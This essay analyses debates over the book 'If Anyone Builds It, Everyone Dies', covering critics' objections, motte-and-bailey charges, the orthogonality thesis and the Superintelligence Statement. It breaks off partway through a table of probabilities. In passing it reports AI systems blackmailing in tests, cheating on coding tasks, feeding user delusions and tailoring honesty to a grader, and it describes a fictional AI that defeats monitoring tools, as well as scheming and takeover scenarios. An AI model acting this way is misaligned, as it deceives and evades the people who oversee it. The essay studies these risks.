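Collier's main complaint was that the book left out a premise of MIRI's older story, in which AI goes quickly from below human ability to far above it, usually by improving itself faster and faster. She called this fast takeoff a "key plank" of the story and found only two sentences about it in the book's introduction. She thought the claim that humanity gets only one try depended on it. If AI improves gradually, she argued, developers will have more than one try, unless today's systems are so unlike a superintelligence that studying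 them teaches us nothing.

Harms replied that the authors had deliberately written the story of Sable without an intelligence explosion. In the story, Sable can't improve itself much until after humanity has lost control. He also distinguished having only one try from being unable to learn anything beforehand. If there is time for only one attempt to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth, everything engineers already know about spacecraft is useful, but they still can't try again if the attempt fails.

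In the discussion that followed, Collier agreed that her wording about an intelligence explosion was inaccurate. She said she had tried finer distinctions in drafts, then "went with the most extreme formulation". But she maintained that the book's argument needs some radical discontinuity between the first dangerous AI and the systems before it. The authors argue that current plans *will* fail, not just that they might, but if each system is only a little different from the last, what developers learn from one may well work on the next.

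This corrected objection is better than the original. Harms is right that practice doesn't stop a first attempt from being a first attempt, but it can make it more likely to succeed. NASA landed people on the Moon at the first attempt, after earlier missions had rehearsed almost every other stage. To get from "one try" to "everyone dies", the authors must also claim that lessons from weaker AI will carry over badly. They support this by describing unexpected failures of safety training, but Collier is right that their conclusion depends on that claim.

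The same pattern recurred over Collier's claim that Sable develops its own way of reasoning in a machine language that people can't read. Habryka answered that, in the book, the engineers had already built this into the system. Another commenter agreed with Habryka about the text but pointed out that Sable does later develop a new way of thinking, which defeats the monitoring tools. Collier had got a fact wrong, but she could correct it and still argue that the story has a sudden break in it.

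By the end, Harms agreed that the book doesn't show that superintelligence is *certain* to kill everyone. He hoped it would persuade readers that superintelligence is extremely dangerous and worth acting against. Collier had already said she would agree with a book called "If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die".

They also disagreed about what MIRI used to argue. Collier noted that the book expects AI systems to have strange values partly because developers grow them, although Yudkowsky already expected strange values in 2006, when he assumed that people would build AI by hand. She thought his reason then was that an AI's values would change drastically as it improved itself. Harms remembered a different reason, that nobody knew how to write down the right values or a process that would find them. The old texts about specifying values fit his account better.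 Reaching the same conclusion from opposite premises is consistent if both methods of building AI fail, though it can look suspicious. The authors then have to show that training fails, since developers now use it.

### The charge that nothing could refute the argument

In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, wrote that the book comes "closer than anything else to a canonical case for AI doom". But they said it was hard to answer because it doesn't state its premises clearly and relies on parables. In the chapter on why training produces the wrong goals, they counted roughly 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI called Mink, but effectively no experimental research.

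Barnett and colleagues' central charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is unfalsifiable, meaning no observation could count against it. When a chatbot is friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that its developers trained it until it sounded friendly, so its friendliness shows little about its motives. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could likewise suspect a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

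Another part of Barnett and colleagues' essay undermines their charge that the theory of "alien drives" is unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement lists six kinds of bad behaviour by real AI systems, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and feeding users' delusions. They write that these cases look just like what their theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and flattery are all human failings, so the list supports the opposite theory. But if evidence can count against alien drives, the theory is falsifiable.

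A narrower charge is that Yudkowsky and Soares treat bad behaviour as strong evidence and good behaviour as weak evidence. That can be legitimate, as long as good behaviour still counts as some evidence. Suppose someone thinks alien and human-like drives are equally likely, and expects a model to blackmail someone in a test 30 percent of the time if its drives are alien and 10 percent if they are human-like. Blackmail should raise her confidence in alien drives to 75 percent, but its absence should lower it only to about 44 percent. A million friendly conversations aren't a million independent pieces of evidence if the same training explains all of them.

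Barnett and colleagues also attribute to the book a prediction that its argument doesn't require. They write that the theory would most naturally lead us to expect AI systems to be plotting to kill everyone already. But a system that knew it was too weak to succeed would have little reason to plot, as Harms had pointed out in his answer to Collier. This defence makes the theory harder to test, because the most dangerous behaviour might then appear only in systems too powerful to test safely. Researchers can still test earlier steps in the argument, such as whether training gives a model the goal its developers intended.

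Barnett and colleagues' best argument is that gradient descent differs from evolution. Natural selection can shape an animal's behaviour only through its genome, which contains nothing the animal learns during its life, while gradient descent adjusts every number in a network directly. They think this makes gradient descent more like human learning, and that people raised to believe that lending at interest is wrong usually do come to believe it. This difference does weaken the comparison with evolution, but it doesn't answer Daniel's argument that systems with different goals can get the same scores. Finer control over a network's numbers helps developers choose between goals only if those goals lead to different behaviour in training.

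One commenter on the essay thought the dispute about alien preferences was a distraction. The commenter argued that people's preferences differ too, and that a human who became superintelligent might be disastrous for everyone else, probably because of ordinary selfishness. The commenter accepted that Yudkowsky and Soares made the argument about alien drives, but wished that Barnett and colleagues "had also tried to make it stronger before refuting it".

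The suggested repair weakens one of the essay's objections. If any powerful agent whose goals differ from ours is dangerous, it is not very reassuring that the blackmailing models were behaving like people. But the repaired argument supports a weaker conclusion, because a selfish superintelligence might keep other people alive. Barnett and colleagues also had a reply to the book's authors, who favour enhancing human intelligence. They argued that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept AI systems that are morally similar to humans. The commenter can reject the premise that superintelligent humans are acceptable, because he or she thinks they would be dangerous too.

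Failing to improve an argument is not a fallacy, and Barnett and colleagues described this one accurately enough to refute it. Another participant defended them by arguing that many people believe the book's argument as it stands. Addressing a stronger version would have made the essay more useful to readers who don't believe the book's version.

### Whether a critic has to read the supplement

Barnett and colleagues read and used the supplement, but it didn't persuade them. In response to the objection that AI might improve slowly, the supplement compares AI systems to captive dragons that will roast their owners once they mature, however long that takes. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether growing up slowly would make dragons safer, because dragons don't exist. Critics who read only the book have been told that the answers to their objections were online.

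What a critic must read depends on what she claims. She can support "The book doesn't explain why progress won't be gradual" by reading only the book. Before claiming that "Yudkowsky and Soares have no answer to gradual progress," she should also look at the supplement. The book can omit replies to objections that appear in the supplement. But if the supplement contains a premise the main argument needs, the argument in the book is incomplete, and a critic can fairly say so.

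Unlike a printed page, the supplement can also change. A reader complained that it compared specialised AI chips with ordinary computer processors, when it should have compared them with consumer graphics chips. One of its writers defended the comparison but said the team had updated the text and added a clearer footnote. Anyone who criticises the supplement should say when they read it, because the text may change before someone replies.

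The same rule applies to defenders. MacAskill said he had made his views clear elsewhere, including in a podcast. Bensinger could criticise the review without hearing the podcast, but he needed more than the review to describe what MacAskill wanted governments to do.

### Whether a popular book is the best case

Harms calls it a "101-level book" that the authors deliberately kept short. He thinks a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as the authors has made a mistake, because nobody should become extremely confident about a controversial subject after reading one book. He attributes the authors' own pessimism to years of looking for solutions without finding any.

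That is good advice to readers, but it makes the book a doubtful choice as the official version. If the authors' confidence rests on experience that a short book can't convey, refuting the book need not refute their reasons for confidence. But readers can't check those reasons, so they can judge only the thesis and the support the authors give for it. A review in The Argument, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, similarly argues that when a book claims we are all going to die, the only question that matters is whether the claim is correct.

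A book can be the best introduction to an argument without being its strongest version. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Shlegeris called the book's first two parts the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience, and said he would happily recommend the book. He also said that it failed to address counterarguments he considers crucial, and that its thesis hadn't persuaded him.

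Collier also distinguished the book from the wider argument. She wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares had made a cogent and consistent argument elsewhere, though she disagreed with that one too. Her readers therefore know that a better version may exist, and she can't fairly be accused of presenting a weak version as the best one.

The old posts may not be the better version of the argument. Bensinger quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the book puts little weight on an older thesis, that an AI could get most human values right and still ruin the future by missing one. Yudkowsky now thinks current methods are too crude to get even that close. A critic who took Collier's advice might therefore refute a thesis the authors no longer emphasise. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* describes the opposite problem, that the authors have tried to adopt a broader picture of AI but still sound as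 if they are thinking within the old one.

MacAskill's expectation was still reasonable. Two leading proponents had written a whole book on the subject, and he allowed for simplification. He could fairly conclude that they had missed an opportunity, but not that nobody could make a stronger case.

### What a refutation means for people who believe less

Many people who reject the book's thesis still fear AI. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* uses the book's presentation to state the worry about alien AI systems. The paper's author is more optimistic than Yudkowsky and Soares that such systems might turn down a chance to seize power, but shares their alarm at the idea of having to test this.

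The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic still. In his review, he estimates a 90 percent chance that people build superintelligent agents. He then gives a 30 percent chance that ordinary training fails to align them, 30 percent that better methods also fail, 40 percent that people don't shut the AI down after a near miss, and 80 percent that it could then defeat humanity. Multiplying these gives a risk of 2.6 percent, which he considers insanely high. In a long reply, Harms objects that the calculation leaves out other routes to disaster, such as someone using an obedient AI to kill.

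A critic who shows only that catastrophe isn't nearly certain refutes the book but not Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of 2.6 percent. That estimate assumes that ordinary training succeeds 70 percent of the time, and it would fall to about 0.4 percent if a critic showed that the success rate was 95 percent.

MacAskill and Collier mostly make the first kind of criticism. Bensinger thought that MacAskill should have said more about where he agreed with MIRI, since over 100,000 people may have seen his review. Bensinger would have felt much better about the review if it had included one sentence saying that the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable. Shlegeris replied that the authors had chosen to emphasise a very strong claim, so reviewers could reasonably respond to that claim. He is right, and Bensinger accepted this, but MacAskill could easily have added the sentence, and it would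 have prevented most of the argument.

The weaker claim may not support the same policy, either. Mowshowitz argues that even Marcus's more moderate view, that a superintelligence would have a large chance of defeating humanity, is reason enough not to build one. MacAskill answers that if the risk is closer to 10 percent and many smaller measures would reduce it, a worldwide ban is no longer the only measure that would help. He knows of nobody who believes both that the risk is 10 percent and that only a ban would lower it, though someone could.

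If Barnett and colleagues are right that training gives developers close control over what an AI cares about, and that repeated testing and correction will keep working, then people who put the risk at 5 percent should worry less too. Their complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares offer little evidence doesn't give these people a reason to worry less, because they can rely on other evidence, such as the 2026 experiment in which o3's honesty came to depend on what it thought its grader wanted.

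## Charges of retreating from a bold claim to a modest one

Yudkowsky and Soares claim in their book's title that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence, but Harms, while defending the book, eventually agreed that it doesn't show this to be certain. A critic might call that a motte-and-bailey, which means asserting a bold claim, retreating to a modest one when challenged, and returning to the bold one afterwards. This is a more serious charge than exaggeration, because it implies that the speaker will never give up the bold claim, even when it is refuted.

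Shackel (2005), in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, took the name "motte and bailey" from a type of medieval castle. People wanted to live on the bailey, a pleasant stretch of land protected only by a ditch. When attackers pressed hard, they withdrew to the motte, a dank stone tower on a mound, and returned once the attackers gave up. Shackel thought that some philosophical doctrines survived by a similar "systematic vacillation" between a bold claim and a modest one. One of his examples is Michel Foucault, who wrote that truth "is already power" but also defined truth as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Substituting that definition for the word "truth" turns his dramatic statements into ordinary remarks about institutions.

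The same substitution is a useful check in other disputes. When someone says they meant only the modest claim, a critic can replace the bold claim with it throughout the argument and see whether the conclusions still follow.

### Conditions for a fair charge

A fair charge against a person has to meet four conditions:

1. The same person makes both claims.
2. That person actually asserted the bold claim.
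3. He retreated to the modest claim when someone challenged the bold one.
4. He later returned to the bold claim without new support for it.

Suppose Daniel tells an interviewer that training will produce a scheming AI. Ruth asks how he knows, and he says he only meant that it could. If he tells a conference a month later that training will produce one, and offers no new argument, Ruth can fairly accuse him of a motte-and-bailey.

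If Daniel had kept to "could" after talking to Ruth, he would have made an honest concession. If he had gone back to "will" because of a new experiment, he would have changed his mind for a reason. If Ada had said "will" while Daniel only ever said "could", neither would have retreated.

Daniel might also have been simplifying, for example by saying "will" on the radio but "will probably" in an article published the same week. That is acceptable if he gives the careful version to anyone who asks and draws no conclusion that depends on the simple one. Ruth can still complain that he misled listeners who never saw the article, but she would then be accusing him of exaggeration.

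The fourth condition, that the person goes back to the bold claim when the argument is over, is easy to forget. Scott Alexander included it in his definition in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), which helped to popularise the term. None of the conditions requires dishonesty. A commenter on the forum post *Against accusing people of motte and bailey* described making the switch accidentally in private thought and barely noticing it.

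People accused of retreating from a bold claim to a modest one often reply that their critics are attacking a straw man. *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* quotes a warning that people who switch between versions of a theory can exploit the ambiguity to accuse their critics of misrepresenting them. So a critic who is told "That is not my argument" needs to know what the other person said before and what they say next.

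### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in 2012. His definition, quoted in Müller and Cannon's *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), is that nearly any degree of intelligence could "in principle" accompany nearly any final goal. People use the thesis to answer those who assume that a very intelligent machine would automatically be kind.

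The phrase "in principle" makes the orthogonality thesis a claim about what is possible. Müller and Cannon illustrate it with chess computers, which differ greatly in ability but all have the same goal. Programmers chose that goal. The thesis is therefore compatible with a world in which developers nearly always get the goals they want, and it can't show by itself that bad goals are likely.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses AI advocates in the effective altruism movement of using the modest claim as cover for two bolder ones. The first is that there is a substantial chance of AI being unfriendly. The second is that we can infer almost nothing about an AI's goals from its intelligence, so alignment is extremely unlikely because so few possible goals suit humans. The essay partly blames the name, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". It also finds an ambiguity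 in a later paper by Stuart Armstrong, which says that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the goals an agent could have. This can mean either that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible or that nearly all are equally likely.

The essay reports two small polls its author ran to measure the confusion. In one, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose an answer about what is possible. The essay acknowledges that some people in the first poll may have understood "no relationship" as "no strict logical implication", and that an early comment may have influenced the second. The polls suggest that the name confuses people, but they don't show that anyone switches between the claims.

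On this evidence, Bostrom doesn't meet the conditions for this charge. The essay itself says that neither he nor Armstrong meant to mislead anyone. It also notes Bostrom's separate reason to expect strange goals, that a simple goal such as maximising paperclips would be easier to build into an AI. That reason may be wrong, but it is an open argument about how likely such goals are.

The essay also names later users of the bolder claims. One paper on disaster planning cites Bostrom for the statement that an AI's goals are "essentially arbitrary", a much stronger claim than one about what is possible "in principle". Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked why anyone should expect to hit a tiny target in an enormous space of possible goals without a specific reason. This counting argument has the same weaknesses as others of its kind, but Miles offered it openly in support of the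 bold claim. The essay doesn't show either Miles or the planners retreating to a more modest claim.

The best evidence for this charge shows a different mistake. When the author doubted that the risk was high, several people answered by paraphrasing Bostrom's remark that intelligence and motivation are like two axes of a graph. They were offering a reason for the modest claim as if it supported a bold one. A critic can prove this mistake from a single conversation, without checking what the speaker says later. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) avoids it by saying that we shouldn't expect something merely because it could be built, and then giving further arguments about the goals that training produces.

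Critics also blur the two claims. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values. It then states the thesis as a claim about what an agent could do in theory, which requires no such separation. It objects that evolved creatures learn what they need to survive, so their intelligence is never free of values. This may help predict the goals of evolved minds, but it doesn't show that other combinations of intelligence and values are impossible. A defender who points this out is retreating only if they previously claimed that intelligence and values are always separate.

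### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon object to a change of meaning within a single argument. They reconstruct the case for existential risk from two premises: that people may well build superintelligent AI, which they couldn't control, and that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. The conclusion is that such an AI puts humanity's existence at risk.

Some critics accept both premises of the argument but think each is true of a different kind of intelligence. The first is about general intelligence, which covers virtually everything people do with their minds, including ethical thought. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given goal. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

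Müller and Cannon think that using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout doesn't help. A generally intelligent system could reflect on its goals as humans do, and might give up a bad one, so the second premise becomes doubtful. A purely instrumental system, such as a superhuman Go program, never considers anything outside the game. To be dangerous, it would have to do so and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. They ask why a system that can work this out would never work out that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

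Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent system could reflect on its goals, but argues that until it changes its current goal, it can judge alternatives only by that goal. A system whose goal is to make paperclips would decide whether to preserve ecosystems instead by comparing how many paperclips each choice leads to. It would usually keep its goal, though it might switch if a stronger AI threatened to destroy it and offered to maintain a mountain of paperclips in return for switching.

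Häggström has a similar answer about promises. Intelligence helps a system avoid false beliefs as well as acquire true ones. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then the claim that keeping a promise is better, other things being equal, is false. A very intelligent Go player could consider the claim and reject it.

One of Müller and Cannon's own examples supports him. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier and general intelligence to a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But their general has only changed her plan, since she still wants to win the war.

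Häggström accepts that his reply would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent system would discover and feel compelled to obey. He doubts this but doesn't rule it out. He also assumes a system with one clear final goal, though he says humans may not have one. He therefore defends the claim that a superintelligence *could* have terrible goals and keep them, but doesn't show that training would produce such a system.

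He concludes that the argument survives because its claim is only that there is a risk, which he defines as a probability above zero. This claim is so modest that a one-in-a-billion chance would make it true. Müller and Cannon's argument is similarly modest in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, the summary they posted for discussion, where the AI "might" have a goal at odds with human existence.

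In a footnote, though, Häggström puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years at roughly 10 percent. He states this bold claim in the same paper as his modest one and says that his reasons for it are in a book, so he is not defending the bold claim by retreating to the modest one, although it may look that way. It would be a mistake to cite his defence of the orthogonality thesis as support for the 10 percent estimate, and Häggström does not do so.

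### The book and its politics

In the autumn of 2025, Raemon, who helps to run LessWrong, wrote a forum post about mottes and baileys in AI discourse. Raemon shares Yudkowsky and Soares's alarm but understood why some people were wary of agreeing with their book, fearing that agreeing to a simple statement would commit them to a political programme they disliked. Raemon compared this with the idea of privilege, saying that it is useful to notice that society favours some people in ways they find hard to see, but that some who say this go on to demand that the privileged feel guilty and make large sacrifices.

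In Raemon's account, the motte, or more modest claim, is the book's full thesis, including its conditions about current techniques and understanding, though most people would call even that extremely bold. The worry was about what might follow it. But a policy is a further conclusion, not a bolder version of the prediction. It needs additional premises, such as that governments could enforce a ban without doing more harm than good, so a reader can accept the prediction and reject the policy.

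Raemon defended MIRI by arguing that it openly states its most demanding conclusions, including that governments should be willing to go to war over illegal data centres. Saying this in public is not a retreat to a safer claim. The book also states its policy proposals openly.

The short title simplifies the thesis. *The title is reasonable* defends it, quotes the conditions it leaves out, and allows that it may have been a mistake if more optimistic people turn out to be right. Harms's concession to Collier doesn't amount to a motte-and-bailey either, because he didn't write the book and no one has shown that he went back to claiming certainty.

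Raemon was less confident about everyone else. Raemon wrote that MIRI's researchers are careful at their best but not always, and that many people who share their fears are hardly careful at all. Raemon accused nobody in particular, and advised people who propose a simple statement to say at the same time what larger demands they have in mind.

### The Superintelligence Statement

The other text that worried Raemon was the Superintelligence Statement, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released in October 2025. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that its signatories also included Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. In one sentence, they called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably".

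Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, objected that people were signing something pleasant that would be unpleasant to implement. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports the exchange that followed. Ball feared that enforcing the prohibition would require a global body with almost unchecked power. Alexander replied that people can agree on a value first and work out a plan later, and Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, said that campaigners against child labour didn't have to define "child" or "labour" first. Ball answered that he would have stayed silent if the Statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". The condition about proving safety concerned him because he didn't see how research could continue under it.

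Tegmark and Ball then debated on a podcast (*Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). Shapira opened by reading out the Statement and asking Tegmark to defend it. Ball objected that a law would have to define superintelligence and would probably ban useful systems. Tegmark replied that the law needn't mention superintelligence and that companies would have to show independent experts that a system was safe enough, as drug companies do. Ball pointed out that this was a licensing regime "instead of" a ban, and Tegmark said it was inspired by how governments treat other technologies.

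Tegmark later said that no one should be allowed to build superintelligence before people can control it. Later still, he said he would be very happy to start with "one very light requirement", that before launch, companies make a good quantitative case that their system won't overthrow the US government.

This case comes closest so far to fitting the charge, because the same person defended a bold proposal, moved to a more modest one under challenge, and at one point sounded as if they were defending the bold one again. The two proposals overlap, since a prohibition that ends once developers have shown their system to be safe works much like a licence. But the Statement restricts development and requires public support, whereas the light requirement applies only at launch and does not involve the public. The difference mattered to Ball, who said he might have supported a statement calling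 for guarantees about how companies test their models.

In Tegmark's favour, he answered the objection about definitions and described the light requirement as a start. He also said that the Statement was deliberately vague because its purpose was to create political will before experts worked out the details. The transcript shows him retreating, but it does not clearly show him returning to the bolder claim without new support. To show that, a critic would need to find a later occasion on which he treated the light requirement as if it had settled the case for the full prohibition.

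The signatories differ among themselves too. The version of the press release now on the institute's website, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Tegmark as saying that experts want to "ban" superintelligence, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, as saying that the Statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Neither man changed his position. They interpret the same sentence differently, and a statement meant for thousands of signatories has to be open to more than one interpretation.

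Tegmark's exaggeration of the institute's poll is a plainer fault, because a critic can prove it without showing any retreat to a more modest claim. He says in the press release that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll found that only 5 percent supported the current lack of regulation, while 64 percent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The 64 percent figure is much closer to what the Statement asks for.

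Opponents exaggerated as well. Mowshowitz reports that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter, although it doesn't ask anyone to stop developing ordinary AI. Critics attack a straw man if they invent a bold claim like this and then call the real one a retreat.

### Accepting some slippage for a coalition

One commenter on Raemon's post thought a mild motte-and-bailey might be justified if it helped unite people who worry about AI for different reasons. The commenter would present two messages side by side on television: that a list of popular people think nobody should build superintelligence, and that a rogue superintelligence might kill everyone. The commenter thought it would usually waste the audience's attention to add that some of those people don't believe the second message, but that it would go too far to say outright that they all do.

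Tegmark said in the podcast that signatories had very different reasons for signing. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral, feared losing control of AI, which he saw as a threat to national security. Bannon feared that superintelligence would leave workers dependent on handouts, and religious leaders were concerned about human dignity. If a broadcaster showed their names beside a warning about extinction, many viewers would think they had all endorsed that warning, when some had endorsed only the statement they signed.

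This resembles refuting a weak man and letting readers assume that no better argument exists, because in both cases each statement is accurate but the audience draws a false conclusion. It isn't strictly a motte-and-bailey, since nobody has to retreat. The practice also gives opponents a reason to distrust the next joint statement. Another commenter, who thought catastrophe unlikely, preferred clarity because it would help whichever side was right. Saying that the signatories had various reasons would easily prevent the false impression.

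### "No evidence" and a negligible amount

Critics of AI risk arguments have to meet the same conditions. Belrose and Pope titled their 2024 essay "Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom". When a reader on another forum objected that the title overstated their conclusion, Belrose called this an isolated demand for rigour, a strict standard that people apply only to claims they dislike. She thought saying "no evidence" was fine when the amount was negligible.

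Belrose co-wrote the essay, so the first condition holds, and the title does state the bold claim. She also gave a weaker reading when challenged. But the two claims differ very little. An argument that multiplies the odds of scheming by 1.01 would raise a 1 percent estimate to about 1.01 percent, and hardly anyone would act differently because of that. Replacing "no" with "negligible" throughout the essay would leave its conclusions exactly as well or as badly supported as before.

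Retreating to a modest claim helps only when it is much safer than the bold one, and "negligible" is almost as hard to defend as "no". Carlsmith thinks his hazy version of the argument gives scheming substantial weight. If he is right, and the argument multiplies the odds of scheming by five, an estimate of 1 percent rises to nearly 5 percent. He would reject Belrose's careful wording as firmly as her title.

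So the "no evidence" title doesn't amount to a motte-and-bailey, but it does overstate the essay's results in other ways. It covers every counting argument, including those that the essay's parody doesn't refute. It also refers to "doom", though the essay is mainly about scheming, which is only one route to doom. When the same reader said that Belrose had rebutted only one argument for scheming, she defended the essay's scope by replying that it also discusses simplicity, though in less depth.

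Thornley's title, "There are no coherence theorems", deserves the same treatment, since he defined his terms at the start and didn't go back to denying the theorems he had excluded. Shackel is stricter about titles. He counts Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann's *The Social Construction of Reality* as an early example of the move he criticises, because they explain near the start of the book that they mean the construction of *belief*. By that standard, Belrose and Thornley might have made the same move, as might Yudkowsky and Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It seems fairer to say that a title can exaggerate, and that an author who corrects it on the first pages has done so before anyone challenged her.

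### Why the charge is hard to prove against a movement

Many of these charges don't name anyone who retreated from one claim to the other. In one forum discussion, a sceptic alleged a motte-and-bailey between the claim that advanced AI could be dangerous, which needs little evidence, and the claim that doom is likely, which needs a great deal. The sceptic added that "many advocates" base the strong claim on technical arguments such as the counting argument. The opponent replied that technical precision was only one of the things that make an argument convincing. The sceptic was right that the two claims need different amounts of evidence, but hadn't shown that this opponent, or anyone else, moved between them.

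*Against accusing people of motte and bailey* uses three groups to explain the difficulty with this charge. The first always makes a sensible claim, the second always makes a wild one, and the third makes the wild claim but falls back on the sensible one. If all three share a label, a critic can quote the third group accurately and then accuse everyone under that label of retreating. A member of the first group can show that they have made only the sensible claim for years, but the critic will call those statements the motte, meaning the safe position people retreat to.

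Counting a movement's bold and modest statements can't show whether individual members switch between them. If half of 100 statements are bold and half are modest, they might come from 50 people who are always bold and 50 who are always modest, or from 100 people who switch. The movement can even appear to retreat under challenge when nobody has, because the careful members may be the ones who answer academic critics while the bold ones talk to journalists.

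The philosopher who coined the term "motte-and-bailey" has since argued that it describes a fault in a doctrine, so critics can fairly bring the charge against different people who profess the same doctrine. Otherwise, some adherents could keep advancing the bold claims while others answered criticism by defending only the modest ones. This is reasonable for a party with a manifesto or an institute that speaks in its own name. It is much harder to apply to people who fear AI for different reasons and have never agreed on a statement of their views, or to their critics, who don't share one either.

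To prove the charge against a person, a critic would need three dated statements, with enough context to show what each one meant. In the first, the person would assert the bold claim. In the second, they would answer a specific challenge by saying they meant only the modest claim. In the third, they would assert the bold claim again or draw a conclusion that depends on it. The critic would also have to check whether the person published new evidence or openly changed their mind between the second and third statements.

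The same sequence would be enough to support the charge against an organisation if all the statements came from its official publications or from people authorised to speak for it. For a looser movement, a critic would need to show that the careful members knowingly rely on those who make the bold claim. Commenters on the forum post suggested asking a careful member to tell the rest of the group publicly that the bold claim is false. If that member privately rejects the claim but refuses to do this, and then shares an article that makes the claim, the critic has good evidence. A refusal alone is weaker evidence, since people have other reasons not to denounce their allies on request.

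## How to decide which version of an argument counts

A critic who wants to prove a motte-and-bailey has to follow what one person said over time. Refuting an argument requires her to choose one version of it to answer, and she has at least five sensible options: the author's most careful statement, the version most people believe, the version people base decisions on, the logically strongest version, and the historical version. The right choice depends on what she is trying to find out.

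### Five rules for choosing

A critic who wants to know whether a particular person is right should answer that person's most careful statement. This rule works well for Carlsmith's 2023 report on scheming, where he sets out two versions of the counting argument and says which he trusts more. The rule fails when no careful statement exists, as with Hubinger's argument about network settings. It can also mislead when the careful statement isn't what convinced its author. Bensinger wrote his five premises to organise a discussion, and he had reached his view in a different way.

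Teachers and journalists often want to correct what the public believes, so they should answer the most widely believed version of an argument. That version is hard to identify because hardly anyone measures what people believe. The two polls about the orthogonality thesis had fewer than 20 respondents each.

Someone judging a law or a grant should look at the version of the argument the decision rests on, even if no careful author holds it. MacAskill described a donor who took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety. MacAskill couldn't persuade the donor to fund it, because the donor equated AI safety with stopping AI development and thought that would never happen. The best argument for AI safety didn't matter to that decision. But decision-makers seldom publish their reasons, and MacAskill could only guess that a magazine article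 by Yudkowsky had given the donor this impression.

Anyone deciding what to believe needs the logically strongest version of an argument. Someone who wants to know whether to worry about AI scheming gains little from learning that a popular argument for worrying is bad. But nobody can be sure they have found the strongest version, and it may be too long to check. One defender of AI risk arguments said that the strongest argument would cover all the ways things could go wrong, while a compact one covers only those that are easiest to argue for.

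The word "strong" also causes confusion, because a strong claim is a bold one, while a strong argument is one that supports its conclusion well. People often strengthen an argument by weakening its claim, as Carlsmith did when he moved from "probably" to "substantial weight". The critic then has to check whether the weaker claim still supports what people want to conclude from it.

The historical version of an argument matters for credit and blame. Barnett needed it in 2023 to ask whether GPT-4 was evidence against what MIRI's researchers had written years earlier. If they had made a false prediction, a better argument later wouldn't change their record. But old texts can be ambiguous, and the record is only indirect evidence about whether the later argument is sound.

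The counting argument shows how much the choice of version matters. The table below records whether each version survives Belrose and Pope's parody, which uses similar reasoning to reach the false conclusion that networks will fail on new examples.

| Rule | Version of the counting argument | Does the parody refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Most careful statement | Carlsmith's hazy version, that scheming deserves substantial weight | No, but it weakens it |
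| Most widely believed | Probably the strict version, that training will probably produce a schemer because more of the possible models are schemers | Yes |
| Decisions rest on it | Unknown; Turner feared that unsound arguments of this kind were shaping policy proposals | Yes, if a proposal needs the strict version; no, if it needs only a serious possibility |
| Logically strongest | Perhaps a count of programs or network settings | No, but nobody knows the numbers it needs |
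| Historical | Hubinger's 2022 talk | Only if he was not counting settings |

A critic may use any of these rules, but her conclusion has to fit the rule she chose. Because Belrose and Pope estimated how likely scheming is, they had to answer the strongest version, not just the popular one. Defenders can make the opposite mistake. If a minister banned a type of training because of the strict version, a better argument might show that the ban was right, but it would not show that the minister had decided well.

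### Numbered premises with probabilities

Choosing a version is easier when authors clearly distinguish their versions. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) divided one argument for catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability. He said this was "not the only version" of the worry.

The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand fairly accurately what they could do by gaining power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or military strategy. An existential catastrophe, roughly, is an event that destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had.

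Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith worked, asked outsiders to review the report, and twelve of them made their reviews public. The table compares his probabilities with those of three reviewers: the philosopher David Wallace, an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team, and Thorstad. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise, shortened | Carlsmith | Wallace | Engineer | Thorstad |
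|---|---|---|---|---|
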